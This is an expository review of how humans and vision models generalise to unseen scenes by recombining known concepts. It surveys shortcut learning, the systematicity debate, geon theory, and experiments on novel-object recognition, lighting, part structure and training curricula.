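# Combining known concepts to understand unseen scenes in human and machine vision

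## What features, concepts and unseen scenes are

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of familiar things correctly the first time it appears. People rely on it constantly when they look around. Someone who has only ever seen red post boxes will recognise a green one, and can pick out the chair in a kitchen they have never seen before. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about four decades over what must happen inside a perceiver to make this possible. The question in computer vision is narrower. A vision model is a neural network that learns an internal code for images from a large set of them, and it is often unclear whether that code contains reusable pieces that would still work for a scene unlike anything in the set.

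*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a viewer who has seen penguins only in snow, knows what a desert looks like, and now sees a penguin in a desert. Most people would find the picture odd but would easily recognize the penguin. How well a model does depends on what it learned "penguin" to mean.

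### A grid with an empty cell

In a toy example, each picture shows one object in one of four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and one of four shapes (cube, sphere, cone, cylinder). A computer draws thousands of training pictures that cover every combination except the blue cube. The pictures still include blue spheres, cones and cylinders, and cubes in the other three colours. The blue cube is a *withheld combination*, and a learner that identifies it correctly on first sight has generalised compositionally.

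A learner that stores pairings needs examples of all sixteen, while a learner that stores colours and shapes separately has only eight items to learn. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the totals are 10,000 and 200. Brady and colleagues connect this difference to children's ability to learn from limited experience, since children see most things only a handful of times, mainly in the same few settings, and with little supervision. The strongest current vision models instead depend on web-scale datasets in which each concept appears often and in many contexts.

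A computer receives an image as a long list of pixel values. An *encoder* turns that list into another, usually much shorter, list of numbers called the *representation*, and later decisions use only the representation. A *decoder* turns a representation into an image. Brady and colleagues use these terms to define perception precisely. Suppose a process f in the world turns underlying facts z into an image x, so that x = f(z). The facts come in groups, or *slots*, one per concept; in the grid, one slot holds the colour and another the shape. Perceiving means recovering the slots from the image. The model may list shape before colour, or use different numbers for the colours, as long as each slot in its representation corresponds to exactly one true slot.

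A model generalises compositionally if it recovers the slots both on the colour-shape pairs in its training data and on new pairs, where the colour and the shape each occurred in training but never together.

Researchers often fit a *linear probe* to test whether a representation encodes "cube", because they can't tell by looking at its 500 numbers. They freeze the encoder, collect representations of labelled images, and find weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b that make the sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b positive for cubes and negative for everything else. If a probe trained on red, green and yellow cubes also gives a positive sum for the blue cube, then the encoder represents "cube" in a way that carries over to the new colour. In the simplest case, *linear factorisation*, the representation of a blue cube is the sum of a vector for blue and a vector for cube.

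### Features that are not concepts

A *feature* here is any measurable property of an image that a model's internal code responds to, whether or not a person would name it. For example, one number in a representation might rise with the amount of white in the lower half of the picture. A *concept* is defined more strictly, as a category or property that keeps its meaning whatever it appears with. "Red" is a concept if it picks out the same property on a cube, a bus and a tomato.

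A feature can give the same answers as a concept until the scenes change. Suppose a training set has 500 penguins, all in snow, and 500 camels, all on sand. The amount of white in the lower half of the picture is enough to classify all thousand correctly, along with any further pictures from the same source, but using it would misclassify a penguin in the desert as a camel. Such a cue is usually called a *shortcut*.

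This happens with real photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that fail on a cow on a beach, and a network that labelled a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives the same example of cows on sand. In its experiments on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual poses and places, three older networks did about 20–30% better when given only the box around the object instead of the whole picture. Some of that gain probably comes from the object filling more of the image, so it is an upper limit on how much the backgrounds hurt performance.

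*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Hans had learned to read the questioner's face and could not answer when he could not see it.

Training alone does not remove shortcuts, because it rewards correct labels on the training images, and cows tend to stand on grass. Relying on "has a green background" may earn nearly the same reward as relying on "has a cow's shape". A learner's *inductive bias*, the built-in preference that decides how it extends what it has learned to new cases, inclines it towards one or the other. The network's design is one source of that preference.

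People use context as well. *Shortcut Learning* notes that they react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but that their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing. *Scene Perception* (Võ, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a "scene grammar" of internalised expectations about which objects belong where, such as shampoo in the shower and towels next to it. Once viewers' eyes land on an object that breaks the grammar, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen, they look at it for longer. Presumably a viewer who finds the hydrant out of place has already recognised both the hydrant and the kitchen. Someone relying on a shortcut would not react this way, because they would identify the object from the kitchen alone.

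Features and concepts differ by degree. A detector that recognises cubes of any colour but fails in dim light is more general than a shortcut but less general than a person's concept of a cube. How well it generalises depends on what changes between training and test.

### Four kinds of novelty

"Unseen scene" covers several different situations, and researchers' terms do not distinguish them well. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, observe that "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition and that some authors use it interchangeably with "compositional generalisation". They distinguish new combinations of features (a model learns from blue circles and red squares, then is tested on blue squares) from new sets of objects and relations (a model learns from stacks of two blocks, then is tested on a stack of three). In vision, an unseen scene can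 also contain a familiar object that looks different or an object that is new.

| Kind of novelty | In the toy world | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known properties | A blue cube | A penguin in a desert |
| New arrangement or relation | A cone on top of a sphere, after training with cones only underneath | A handle across the top of a cylinder instead of on its side |
| New appearance of a known thing | A red cube in fog or under an orange lamp | A familiar car at night, in rain, from above |
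| New object | A ring, when no ring was in the grid | A machine the viewer has never met |

Only the blue cube clearly fits Brady and colleagues' definition, which requires every individual value to have occurred in training. The ring does not fit because "ring" was never a value of the shape slot. The orange lamp does not fit either, unless lighting has its own slot and orange light has already occurred on something else.

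Whether a scene contains a new object or a new arrangement of known parts depends partly on the concepts the viewer already has. An unfamiliar pail is a new object to a learner that represents each household object as an indivisible whole, but a new arrangement to a learner that has concepts of cylinders and curved handles. The second learner will probably find the pail much easier to understand.

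Scenes with several objects pose two difficulties that single objects do not. A perceiver has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape, which researchers call *binding*. And the rule that governs a relation may only become apparent when enough objects are present. Ejaz and Bareinboim give a traffic example with two possible rules: a car brakes if *any* signal controlling it shows "walk", or it brakes if an *odd number* of them do. If no car in the training scenes is controlled by more than one signal, the two rules produce identical behaviour, so no number of such scenes can distinguish them. The rules differ when a car is controlled by two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing. In the simulation, where drivers depart from the rule a fifth of the time, the car then brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

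Real scenes can combine these kinds of novelty. A strange vehicle in fog is a new object with a new appearance, and if a model fails on it, we can't tell from the failure alone which of the two caused it.

### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that combining concepts needs special machinery comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper attacked connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Today's vision models descend from those networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property *systematicity*. Someone who learned a language by memorising a phrase book would lack it, because they could memorise any page without the others.

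Their explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase plus "loves" plus a noun phrase makes a sentence, then anyone who knows the rule and the words can form both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John." They argued that thoughts must have parts too, because thought is systematic in the same way.

They extended the argument to perception and to animals without language. They wrote that it would be strange to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admitted that this was an empirical matter, but they bet that such creatures are rare, which is a bet about new arrangements in the sense used above.

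A second requirement is that the parts keep their meaning when combined. A reader can understand "brown cow" from its parts because "brown" contributes the same meaning as in "brown shoe", but knowing "kicked" and "bucket" helps little in understanding "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this requirement the principle of compositionality. A similar condition separates a concept from a mere feature. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, thought the principle too strict and expected a network to represent coffee differently for a can of coffee than for a man with coffee.

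They accepted that one can build a symbol-processing machine out of network units, but objected that nothing about being a network guarantees systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that one can wire a network to be systematic and can equally well wire one that is not. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma: either networks cannot reproduce systematic behaviour, or they do so by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbol system is what explains the behaviour.

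The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised a good objection to the idea that symbols avoid this problem, which the 2026 paper takes up. He argued that building representations from parts does not guarantee systematicity either. A system could have "John", "loves" and "the girl" as parts and still have rules that permit "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". If he is right, neither architecture guarantees systematicity, and the question is whether a particular system has it after learning.

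The opposing side claims that a statistical learner can acquire reusable structure if its design and training push it that way. By 1994, Smolensky, David Chalmers, Jordan Pollack and others had proposed candidate networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) complained that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. *Systematicity*, which compared human data with simulations, supports a mixed answer. People generalised on the basis of structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said. Two standard kinds of network did not match them, but tensor networks, whose design supports the processing of relations, overcame the limitation.

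More recently, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long stream of small tasks with changing rules and argued that it matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, then found that the model struggles to learn rules even slightly outside its training data. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that networks still lack human-like compositionality. Most of this dispute concerns language and abstract rules, so its conclusions may not apply directly to vision. A trained network could have reusable structure, but anyone who claims that it does has to show it.

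### Objects as arrangements of parts

In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), the psychologist Biederman offered a theory of what the reusable pieces might be in vision. The paper opens with a drawing of an object that belongs to no familiar category. People still agree closely about where its parts begin and end, and describe them with words such as block, cylinder and funnel. After a while they may say that the object looks a bit like a New York hot dog cart.

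In the theory, the visual system cuts an object's outline at its deep concave notches and matches each piece to one of 36 simple volumes, which Biederman called *geons*. The 36 geons come from combining four coarse distinctions: whether the cross section's edges are straight or curved; which of three grades of symmetry it has; whether its size stays constant, expands, or expands and then contracts; and whether the geon's axis is straight or curved (2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36). The theory uses coarse distinctions because people are slow and inaccurate at judging exact lengths and curvatures from memory. These distinctions can also be detected from edge properties, such as straightness and parallelism, that stay the same under most changes of viewpoint, so the theory addresses new appearances as well as new objects.

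Arrangement matters as much as the parts. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. Biederman counted 57.6 ways for two geons to join (the number is fractional because the above-or-below relation is defined for only about 80% of objects), which gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600 two-part objects. A third part raises the total to 154 million. He generously estimated that an adult can readily tell apart 30,000 objects, so geons provide more than enough combinations.

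The experiments support the general idea more than the details. In one study, 48 people saw line drawings for a tenth of a second each and named them as fast as they could. Some drawings showed only a few of the object's parts. People were almost 90% accurate when they saw three or four parts of an object that needed six or nine to look complete. Biederman's later grant report, *Psychophysical Analyses of Perceptual Representations*, adds evidence from priming, where a first look at a picture speeds up a later response. The benefit was just as large when the image changed size or fell elsewhere on the retina, which fits a code for parts better than a code for particular edges. However, Biederman stated that none of the 1987 experiments tested his specific list of 36 parts, or even whether the number of parts is limited.

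The theory also covers only bounded objects, not materials like sand or water. It gives colour and texture a secondary role, so it explains little about how "blue" combines with "cube". It also has difficulty explaining how people easily tell apart objects such as an apple and a pear, which hardly differ in geons.

### Vision composes in several ways

Fodor and Pylyshyn took sentences as their model of combination, and Biederman compared geons to the speech sounds that make up words. In *Compositionality in perception* (2024), the philosopher Lande argued that perception combines parts, but mostly in ways unlike sentences. Lande starts from the standard definition, on which a representation is compositional if and only if what it is about is determined by what its parts are about and how they fit together. Anyone who claims that vision is compositional must therefore explain what the parts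 are, how they can combine, and what the combination means.

Vision science offers many such answers. In one theory, the visual system codes the orientation of a surface in depth as two separate quantities, slant (how steeply it leans away from the viewer) and tilt (the direction in which it leans). In another, it codes an object's motion as the motion it shares with its group plus the remainder. For outline shape alone, Lande surveys six schemes, including chains of short edges, chains of curved segments, and a branching skeleton of symmetry axes in which the fingers of a hand branch off the palm. Some schemes do not use spatial parts.

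These codes restrict combination more than language does. Any noun can go where another noun goes, so "Ida loves the weather" is grammatical. Lande cites work suggesting that the visual system's record of an object has one place each for shape, orientation and size, and that an orientation cannot go in the shape's place. Pieces of contour join up only if they line up reasonably well. The rules of visual combination therefore favour arrangements that are likely to occur in the world, unlike those of language. That might make vision quicker with new but ordinary arrangements and less flexible with bizarre ones, although Lande does not test this.

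Two of Lande's points apply directly to machines. First, compositionality is a property of representations, so a network could have a compositional code without first building the parts and then assembling them. Lande says that deep networks are "not inherently non-compositional". Second, we can test whether a part has its own place in the code by checking whether its representation stays the same when its neighbours change. If people represent a thumb in the same way whatever the other fingers are doing, the thumb probably has a unit to itself. For the grid, the equivalent test is whether the code for "cube" stays the same as the colour varies.

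### What a test score leaves open

Most results about vision models are percentages of correct answers. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the test is *in-distribution*, and a model that relies on a shortcut will pass it. The snow detector, for example, scores 100% on new pictures of snowy penguins and sandy camels. An *out-of-distribution* test, whose images differ systematically from the training set, is more informative, but only if the reader knows how they differ.

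If the training set fills only four cells of the grid (red cubes, blue spheres, green cones and yellow cylinders), every colour goes with exactly one shape. These pictures don't determine whether the label "sphere" refers to the shape or to the colour blue, so if a model trained on them labels a blue cube a sphere, the error is due as much to the data as to the model. If it labels the cube correctly, its inductive bias happened to favour shape. Failing on the blue cube after training on the other fifteen cells would be much stronger evidence against the model, because those pictures show blue on other shapes and cubes in other colours.

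Probes have the same problem. A probe for "penguin" trained only on images of penguins in snow may detect the snow instead of the bird, even if the encoder also represents the bird well. Lande similarly observes that people may need only one part of a rich representation to succeed at a recognition task, so a single task seldom shows everything the representation contains.

When a model has learned from web images, the tester usually does not control which combinations of concepts appeared in training and may not be able to check. Even a combination as unlikely as a penguin in a desert may have been there, since a collection of billions of pictures could well include zoo penguins on sand, cartoon penguins under palm trees, and a few hundred photographs edited to put penguins in deserts. If it does, the model may not need to recombine known concepts to answer correctly.

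## How people recognise new objects and new arrangements

To study how people recognise unfamiliar objects, psychologists usually show participants computer-generated shapes or letters from a script the participants cannot read. They then count how many examples people need and test which changes make recognition harder.

There are two competing explanations of how people recognise new things. On the parts account, people describe a new thing using parts and relations they already know, and remember that description, as in Biederman's geon theory. On the features account, people already have such a good general-purpose code for images that a very simple rule applied to it is enough. Tarr and Bülthoff, in *Image-based object recognition in man, monkey and machine*, describe an older form of the dispute, over whether people store an object as a configuration of 3D parts or as local features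 seen from particular viewpoints. They favoured the stored views.

### Telling two new objects apart

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, tested the features account quantitatively. They generated 128 abstract 3D shapes and paired them into 64 tasks. In each task, participants saw 100 grey pictures, each showing one of the two shapes for about a fifth of a second. After each picture, they pressed one of two keys and were told whether they were right. The shape could appear at any angle and at different sizes and positions, in front of an unrelated natural background, and no picture was repeated. Seventy people took part, 50 of them in each task.

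Participants could only guess on the first picture, but after that single example they were right 65% of the time on average on the second. They needed about four examples to reach 75%, and by the hundredth picture they were at 87%. On the most difficult tenth of pairs, accuracy over the whole task averaged only about 65%. These people were a selected group, because Lee and DiCarlo excluded anyone who scored below 85% on a warm-up with elephants and bears.

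The same pictures then went to 2,408 models, each with a frozen encoder and a simple learning rule. The encoders were layers of networks that had already learned to label photographs. The rule is in effect a linear probe that learns one picture at a time. For each key the model keeps its own weights w for the representation x, and it presses the key whose weighted total is higher. After the feedback it updates the weights by

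w ← w + βx

where β is a single number that depends on the outcome. In one version, β is large when the reward differed a lot from what the total had predicted. Nothing else in the model changes, and it never builds an explicit description of the object.

The best 1% of these models differed from the human learning curves by about 8 percentage points. Even a perfect model would have differed by about 5, because the human data are noisy. The best models also tended to do worse on the pairs that people found hard. Differences between encoders accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how well the models matched people, while differences between the seven learning rules accounted for less than 0.1%. This is good evidence for the features account, at least for this task.

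All 2,408 models did significantly worse than people over the first five pictures, though many caught up or overtook them by the end. Of the 22 people who completed all 64 tasks, five beat the best model overall, averaging 92% correct against its 88%. The true gap may be wider, because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which is too short to move their eyes to an informative part of the object.

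Lee and DiCarlo leave the cause of the early gap open. People might have better features than these networks, or they might build a structured model of the object, which no model in the study could do. The networks' slow early learning fits both explanations.

### One picture, then a new size, place or angle

In a second experiment, Lee and DiCarlo showed participants one picture of each object, repeated over ten trials, and then tested them on altered versions. People were nearly perfect when the object moved, when it rotated within the picture, and when the background or contrast changed. They did worse the more the object was resized, rotated in depth or blurred. The models that had best matched people in the first experiment were less accurate than people when the object changed size or when the picture was blurred, noisy or missing pixels.

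Psychologists have long disagreed about whether recognising an object depends on the viewpoint. In *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, Tjan and Legge (1998) recount Biederman and colleagues' finding that people recognise new objects from any viewpoint when the objects consist of geons. But studies with bent wires, blobs, synthetic animals and faces found that recognition depends on the view. The choice of objects may explain much of the conflict. Bent wires lack the stable edge differences that distinguish geons, and differ mainly in angles whose appearance changes with the viewpoint.

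Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, tested whether people can recognise a new object when its size or position changes. They flashed a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds to people who could not read Korean, then flashed a second letter and asked whether the two were the same. When the letters appeared at the centre of gaze, accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 50% for guessing, even if one letter was ten times the size of the other. The change in size had no statistically significant effect.

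Accuracy did, however, depend on position. When participants first saw a letter at the centre of their vision and then had to recognise it off to one side, accuracy fell with distance, and much sooner for small letters. Letters two degrees tall (roughly two finger-widths at arm's length) remained recognisable seven degrees from the centre, while letters half a degree tall became significantly harder to recognise just one degree out. Participants found it even harder to recognise a letter at the centre after learning it at the edge of their vision.

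Three native Korean readers still scored above 85% at the farthest positions where the non-readers had been tested, so poor eyesight away from the centre of gaze can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity evidently widens the range of positions where recognition works. The exact boundaries are uncertain, because that sample is tiny and the two main experiments had only about ten people per condition.

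Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the pattern in networks. They trained an ordinary image network on handwritten digits of many sizes and positions, so that it recognised digits at any size, and then tested it on the Korean letters. Its tolerance to size carried over only partly, with accuracy above chance but clearly below that of people. A second network, which processed every image at several scales at once and represented less detail away from the centre, came closer to people on both size and position. Han and colleagues conclude that human tolerance to size comes from the way vision represents images and not from practice with each object, though they allow that this way of representing images could be inborn or could develop in childhood. The comparison would be more convincing if the ordinary network had trained on something more varied than ten digits.

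### Changed lighting

Moving a lamp across a room can change most of the pixels in a picture of an object without changing the object. In *Why the visual recognition system might encode the effects of illumination*, Tarr, Kersten and Bülthoff (1998) lit new 3D objects from the left or the right, showed viewers two in a row, and asked whether they were the same object. With six objects that were easy to tell apart, a change of light slowed viewers down but did not make them less accurate. After the experimenters added six look-alikes, a change of light made viewers both slower and less accurate.

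Removing the cast shadows eliminated this drop in performance, but viewers then did worse overall. Making the shadows white, which ordinary lighting cannot do, made the drop in accuracy much larger. Viewers therefore seem to use shadows as evidence about an object's 3D shape, and to remember something of them along with the object. In a third experiment, people learned names for six objects under one light. They were slower and less accurate under a new light, whether or not they had practised the viewpoint.

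Shadows interfere less when objects are familiar. Braje, Legge and Kersten (2000), in *Invariant recognition of natural objects in the presence of shadows*, had 24 students name photographs of fruit and vegetables, taken with the flash either beside the lens or off to one side to cast shadows. The students were 83% accurate with shadows and 82% without, and about equally fast. By contrast, blurring the pictures cut accuracy from 90% to 75%, and removing the colour cut it from 89% to 76%. Shadows impaired recognition only in early trials with pure black-and-white images, where a shadow's edge is hard to tell from an object's. The students had a list of the 20 possible foods, though, which must have helped.

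People can also learn to recognise objects despite changes in lighting. In *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*, Bart and Hegdé (2012) trained five volunteers on "digital embryos", similar-looking, lumpy shapes grown by computer. On each trial, volunteers had to find a given embryo among ten lit from a different direction, and they improved markedly over a few hundred trials. The experimenters then showed them only a small patch of an embryo. Performance depended on how much the patch revealed about the embryo's identity to someone who knew what it looked like under each light. The volunteers had apparently learned how particular local details change as the light moves. This fits the features account better than a parts description that ignores lighting, but the evidence comes from only five people and one family of shapes. The experiment used only four lighting directions,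 so it leaves open whether the learning would carry over to a fifth.

People are also clearly less accurate with surfaces and faces when viewing conditions change. In *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, people matched patches of texture, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.8% when the lighting differed between the patches. The drop was small for real textures (97.2% to 91.5%) and large for synthetic ones (92.8% to 70.1%). Presumably real materials offer more of the cues that people have learned to use, in which case tolerance to lighting changes depends on the image containing natural structure.

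The direction of light affects how well people recognise unfamiliar faces. In *About Face*, moving the light sideways made little or no difference to how well people matched faces across views, but they matched front views less accurately when the light came from above or below than when it came from the front. In *Incongruence in Lighting Impairs Face Identification*, people studied faces in bright or dim light and later tried to pick them out. They did better than chance in every condition. When the light level had changed, they recognised fewer of the studied faces but did not mistake more new faces for studied ones.

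A drop of a few points in a machine's score when the light moves is therefore similar to what happens in people. However, most of these experiments changed only the direction or strength of the light, and none combined a new object with heavy fog or a strongly coloured lamp.

### Keeping, moving and replacing parts

The experiments so far mostly ask people to recognise the same object again. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) asked what else would count as the same kind of thing. They showed 17 people eight unfamiliar outlines, one at a time, and asked them to draw twelve new objects of the same category for each, without copying. This produced 1,632 drawings. Other participants had to choose which looked more like a copy of the original, one of these drawings or a real copy. They chose the real copy 95% of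 the time, so the drawings were new objects rather than copies.

The drawings were also recognisable. Fifteen new participants sorted a sample of them back into the eight categories and got 86% right, where chance is 12.5%. They got 79% right even for the drawings least like the originals.

The people who made the drawings mostly kept the parts of the original shape and changed their size, orientation or length. Another group marked matching regions in the drawings and the originals. These matches covered 71% of the original's area, compared with 18% when the drawing came from a different category. When at least three parts matched, they appeared in the same order around the outline 77% of the time, in reverse order 7% of the time, and shuffled 17% of the time. Exchanging the distinctive parts of two shapes made each look like a member of the other's category.

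Tiedemann and colleagues conclude that people infer from one example a model of how such shapes come about, and use it to imagine others. The part exchange is strong evidence that particular parts matter. The sorting result is weaker evidence because the drawings almost always kept the angular or curved character of the originals, so people could have sorted some of them correctly by spikiness alone.

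In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) controlled which parts made up each object. Their "alien figures" consist of one to three flat pieces joined along sides of equal length. Participants saw between one and six figures that shared a name, then decided which of about ten others should have the same name. The examples might all contain one particular piece, consist of any piece joined to a copy of itself, or show the same two pieces in a fixed arrangement. The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the responses of the 77 who passed the attention checks.

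They compared these judgements with a model that learns small programs. Each candidate concept h is a program that generates a set of figures, such as "piece A joined to piece B in any way". The model scores it by

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ᵏ

where k is the number of examples and |h| is the number of figures the program can generate. A program that can't generate all the examples scores zero. The first factor, the prior, is higher for shorter programs. The second favours narrow concepts. Suppose A and B can join in ten ways, and every example shows the same one. After one example, the concept "joined in exactly this way" has ten times the likelihood of "joined in any way". After three examples it has a thousand times the likelihood, because a broad concept would probably have produced some variety by then.

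People only partly followed this logic. They accepted new ways of joining the pieces even after every example had shown the same one, and they accepted rotated figures almost regardless of the evidence. To match their judgments, the model needed a prior probability of 0.999 that rotation could be ignored. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people carry this assumption over from real objects, which usually keep their names when turned.

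| What predicts people's judgements | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full program-learning model | 0.901 |
| Same model, unable to express "any pair of identical pieces" | 0.835 |
| Similarity between written lists of pieces, joins and rotation | 0.813 |
| Same model, unable to express "must contain this piece" | 0.810 |
| Similarity between features from a network trained on photographs | 0.577 |

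The experiment's design favoured the parts account, which makes the gap between the first and last rows weaker evidence for it. Before each trial, participants saw the four possible pieces and learned that every figure consisted of them. Pointing the mouse at a piece highlighted its copies. The network had no such help, and it received line drawings quite unlike its training photographs. The written-list model, which knows the pieces but learns no rules, reaches 0.813, which shows how much this help mattered. The drops from 0.901 when the program model loses one kind of rule are more informative. They occur mainly on the trials that require that rule.

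When asked to build a new figure, many people chose the piece or orientation that would complete a pattern begun by the examples. The program model did not predict this, and Zhou and colleagues had to put small neural networks inside the programs to capture such habits.

### Relations between objects

A new arrangement can involve several whole objects. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025) used an existing set of 23 puzzles in which the answer depends only on how island-like blobs relate to each other. In one puzzle, four blobs form a square in the images that belong to the category and are scattered in those that do not. In another, the two groups of images differ in whether a small blob is inside or outside a large one. The blobs look alike in both groups, so attending to their shapes does not help a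 learner solve the puzzles.

Their model turns each image into a graph with one node per object and a link in each direction between every two objects. Each link holds the probability of relations such as "inside" or "same shape". Because the links have a direction, a cat inside a box gets a different graph from a box inside a cat. To compare two images, the model first works out which object in one plays the role of which object in the other, and then computes

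G = αG(nodes) + (1 − α)G(links)

G(nodes) measures how similar the matched objects are, and G(links) measures how similar their relations are. The model learns α, and on these puzzles it learned to put more weight on relations. It learned from a handful of examples much as people do, and it outperformed a model that summarised each image as a single list of features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network.

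The structured model had a great advantage, though, because Lee and colleagues gave it the objects and relations directly from the program that drew the images. They explain that existing systems can separate the objects in a scene fairly well but still struggle to detect the relations. A version of the model that worked from DINOv2's codes for small patches of the image did worse than the one with perfect graphs. The experiment supports graphs as the format in which people store such concepts, but it doesn't explain how a visual system would get from pixels to the graph.

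### Which training orders help

Unlike these studies, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, withheld combinations in the strict sense of the blue cube. Each coloured shape stood for a place on the screen, and participants had to drag a cartoon pirate there. In one version the colour fixed the column and the shape fixed the row, though nobody told the participants this. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In each of 14 rounds, participants practised nine cues with feedback and then faced the other sixteen without it.

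The choice of nine cues to practise made a large difference. Some people practised one complete row of the grid and then one complete column, so only the colour changed at first, and then only the shape. Others practised the two diagonals, where both changed at every step. Both sets contain enough information to work out all 25 places. About three quarters of the row-and-column group generalised to the withheld cues (47 people), compared with 21 of 61 in the diagonal group.

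People generalised more often when they saw the row first and then the column (47 of 58) than when they saw the same nine cues shuffled together (36 of 60). A second layout, in which one property set the distance from the centre and the other set the direction, was easier overall, and the effects of training there were smaller and statistically borderline. All counts here exclude the roughly one in five people who failed to learn the practised cues.

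Standard neural networks learned the nine cues but mostly failed on the rest. In the grid, none of 63 networks generalised after practising the row and column, while 24 of 61 did after practising the diagonals. People showed the reverse pattern, generalising better after the row and column. Dekker and colleagues then added a second set of connections that strengthened when inputs and outputs varied together, and used them to switch the ordinary connections on or off. The modified networks benefited from the same training orders as people.

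However, people may not have worked out the grid from nothing. Before the task, participants arranged the 25 cues by similarity, and 266 of 476 laid them out as a grid. This group later did better on the grid task, though training order still affected their results. The task is also only partly visual, since everyone could see that a cue was, for example, a blue circle. The difficulty was inferring what it meant, so the result is more about recombining learned meanings than about recognition.

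Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, replicated the task with networks that had first practised on a long series of similar small tasks. After this practice, a network can learn a new task from the examples in its input, without changing its connections. When the networks learned this way, they generalised to withheld pairs and, like people, did better when the examples came in blocks. Networks that learned only by changing their connections failed on the withheld pairs and did worse with blocks, because learning the second block overwrote what they had learned from the first.

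The human advantage for blocks may therefore come from learning how to learn, without special symbolic mechanisms. But the network's advantage for blocks comes partly from its training. In a related experiment on sorting items into categories, Russin and colleagues deliberately trained the network on blocked tasks, and they attribute its advantage to that training.

### Wholes predicted from parts

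Responses in the brain offer a more direct way to look for parts. Pramod and Arun (2017), in *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, joined seven shapes in pairs, one at each end of a short stem, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 objects. They recorded from 180 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, an area that is critical for recognising objects. Then they modelled each neuron's response to an object as

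response to AB = (contribution of A on the left) + (contribution of B on the right) + constant

This method uses 15 numbers to predict each neuron's 49 responses. The predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.68 on average, and at 0.93 for one example neuron. This is the linear factorisation described in the previous section, measured in a living brain.

The formula fitted symmetrical objects as well as the others, even though symmetry is a property of the whole object and not of either part. Pramod and Arun explain that symmetrical objects still stand out because neurons tend to prefer the same part on either side. For a symmetrical object, a neuron therefore adds two strong responses or two weak ones, while its responses to two different parts average out.

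People's behaviour shows the same regularity. The time a viewer takes to find one odd item among identical others measures how different the two kinds look. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (Arun, 2022), a review, reports that these differences, for all 1,176 pairs among 49 objects, follow from 21 differences between parts. The same is true of printed words, which many psychologists had thought people read as wholes. Models built from single letters predicted results for real words as well as for nonsense strings.

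Neurons combine different kinds of properties in different ways. According to Arun, they add their responses to an object's parts, but multiply their response to its identity by a factor for its size, position or viewpoint. Similarly, in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, a neuron's response to a monkey's eyes predicted its response to whole pictures that included them.

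There are exceptions. To predict how different two rectangles look, the model needs the ratio of height to width as well as the height and width themselves. A simple sum fits pairs of objects in familiar positions less well than the same objects in unfamiliar positions. The method also needs objects that an experimenter has assembled from a known set of parts, and Arun concedes that the components of an ordinary photograph are hard to find.

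These results are weaker evidence for the parts account than they seem. A sum of part responses is a single list of numbers that a simple linear rule can use, so the results also fit the features account. Summing can also lose the arrangement. A neuron that responds equally to each part on the left and on the right responds the same way to AB and BA, and people do find mirror-image objects easy to confuse. In the neural recordings, the model was fitted to every combination and tested on repeated showings of the same 49 objects. A stricter test would fit the model to some combinations and predict the others.

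### Structured parts or good features

The two accounts differ most on rules that refer to relations or to "any part at all". No fixed weighting of whole-image features has yet matched people on those puzzles, while structured models do if researchers supply the structure. For recognising a single object after brief looks, the features account comes close to human performance and needs much less to be supplied.

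Better features would probably narrow the remaining gap. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026), a network trained to learn new categories from short sequences of images learned a fixed re-weighting of a pretrained encoder's features. The re-weighted features predicted people's judgements, category learning and reward learning better than the original features in almost every comparison. Because the re-weighting is linear and the encoder stays frozen, this extends the features account without adding parts.

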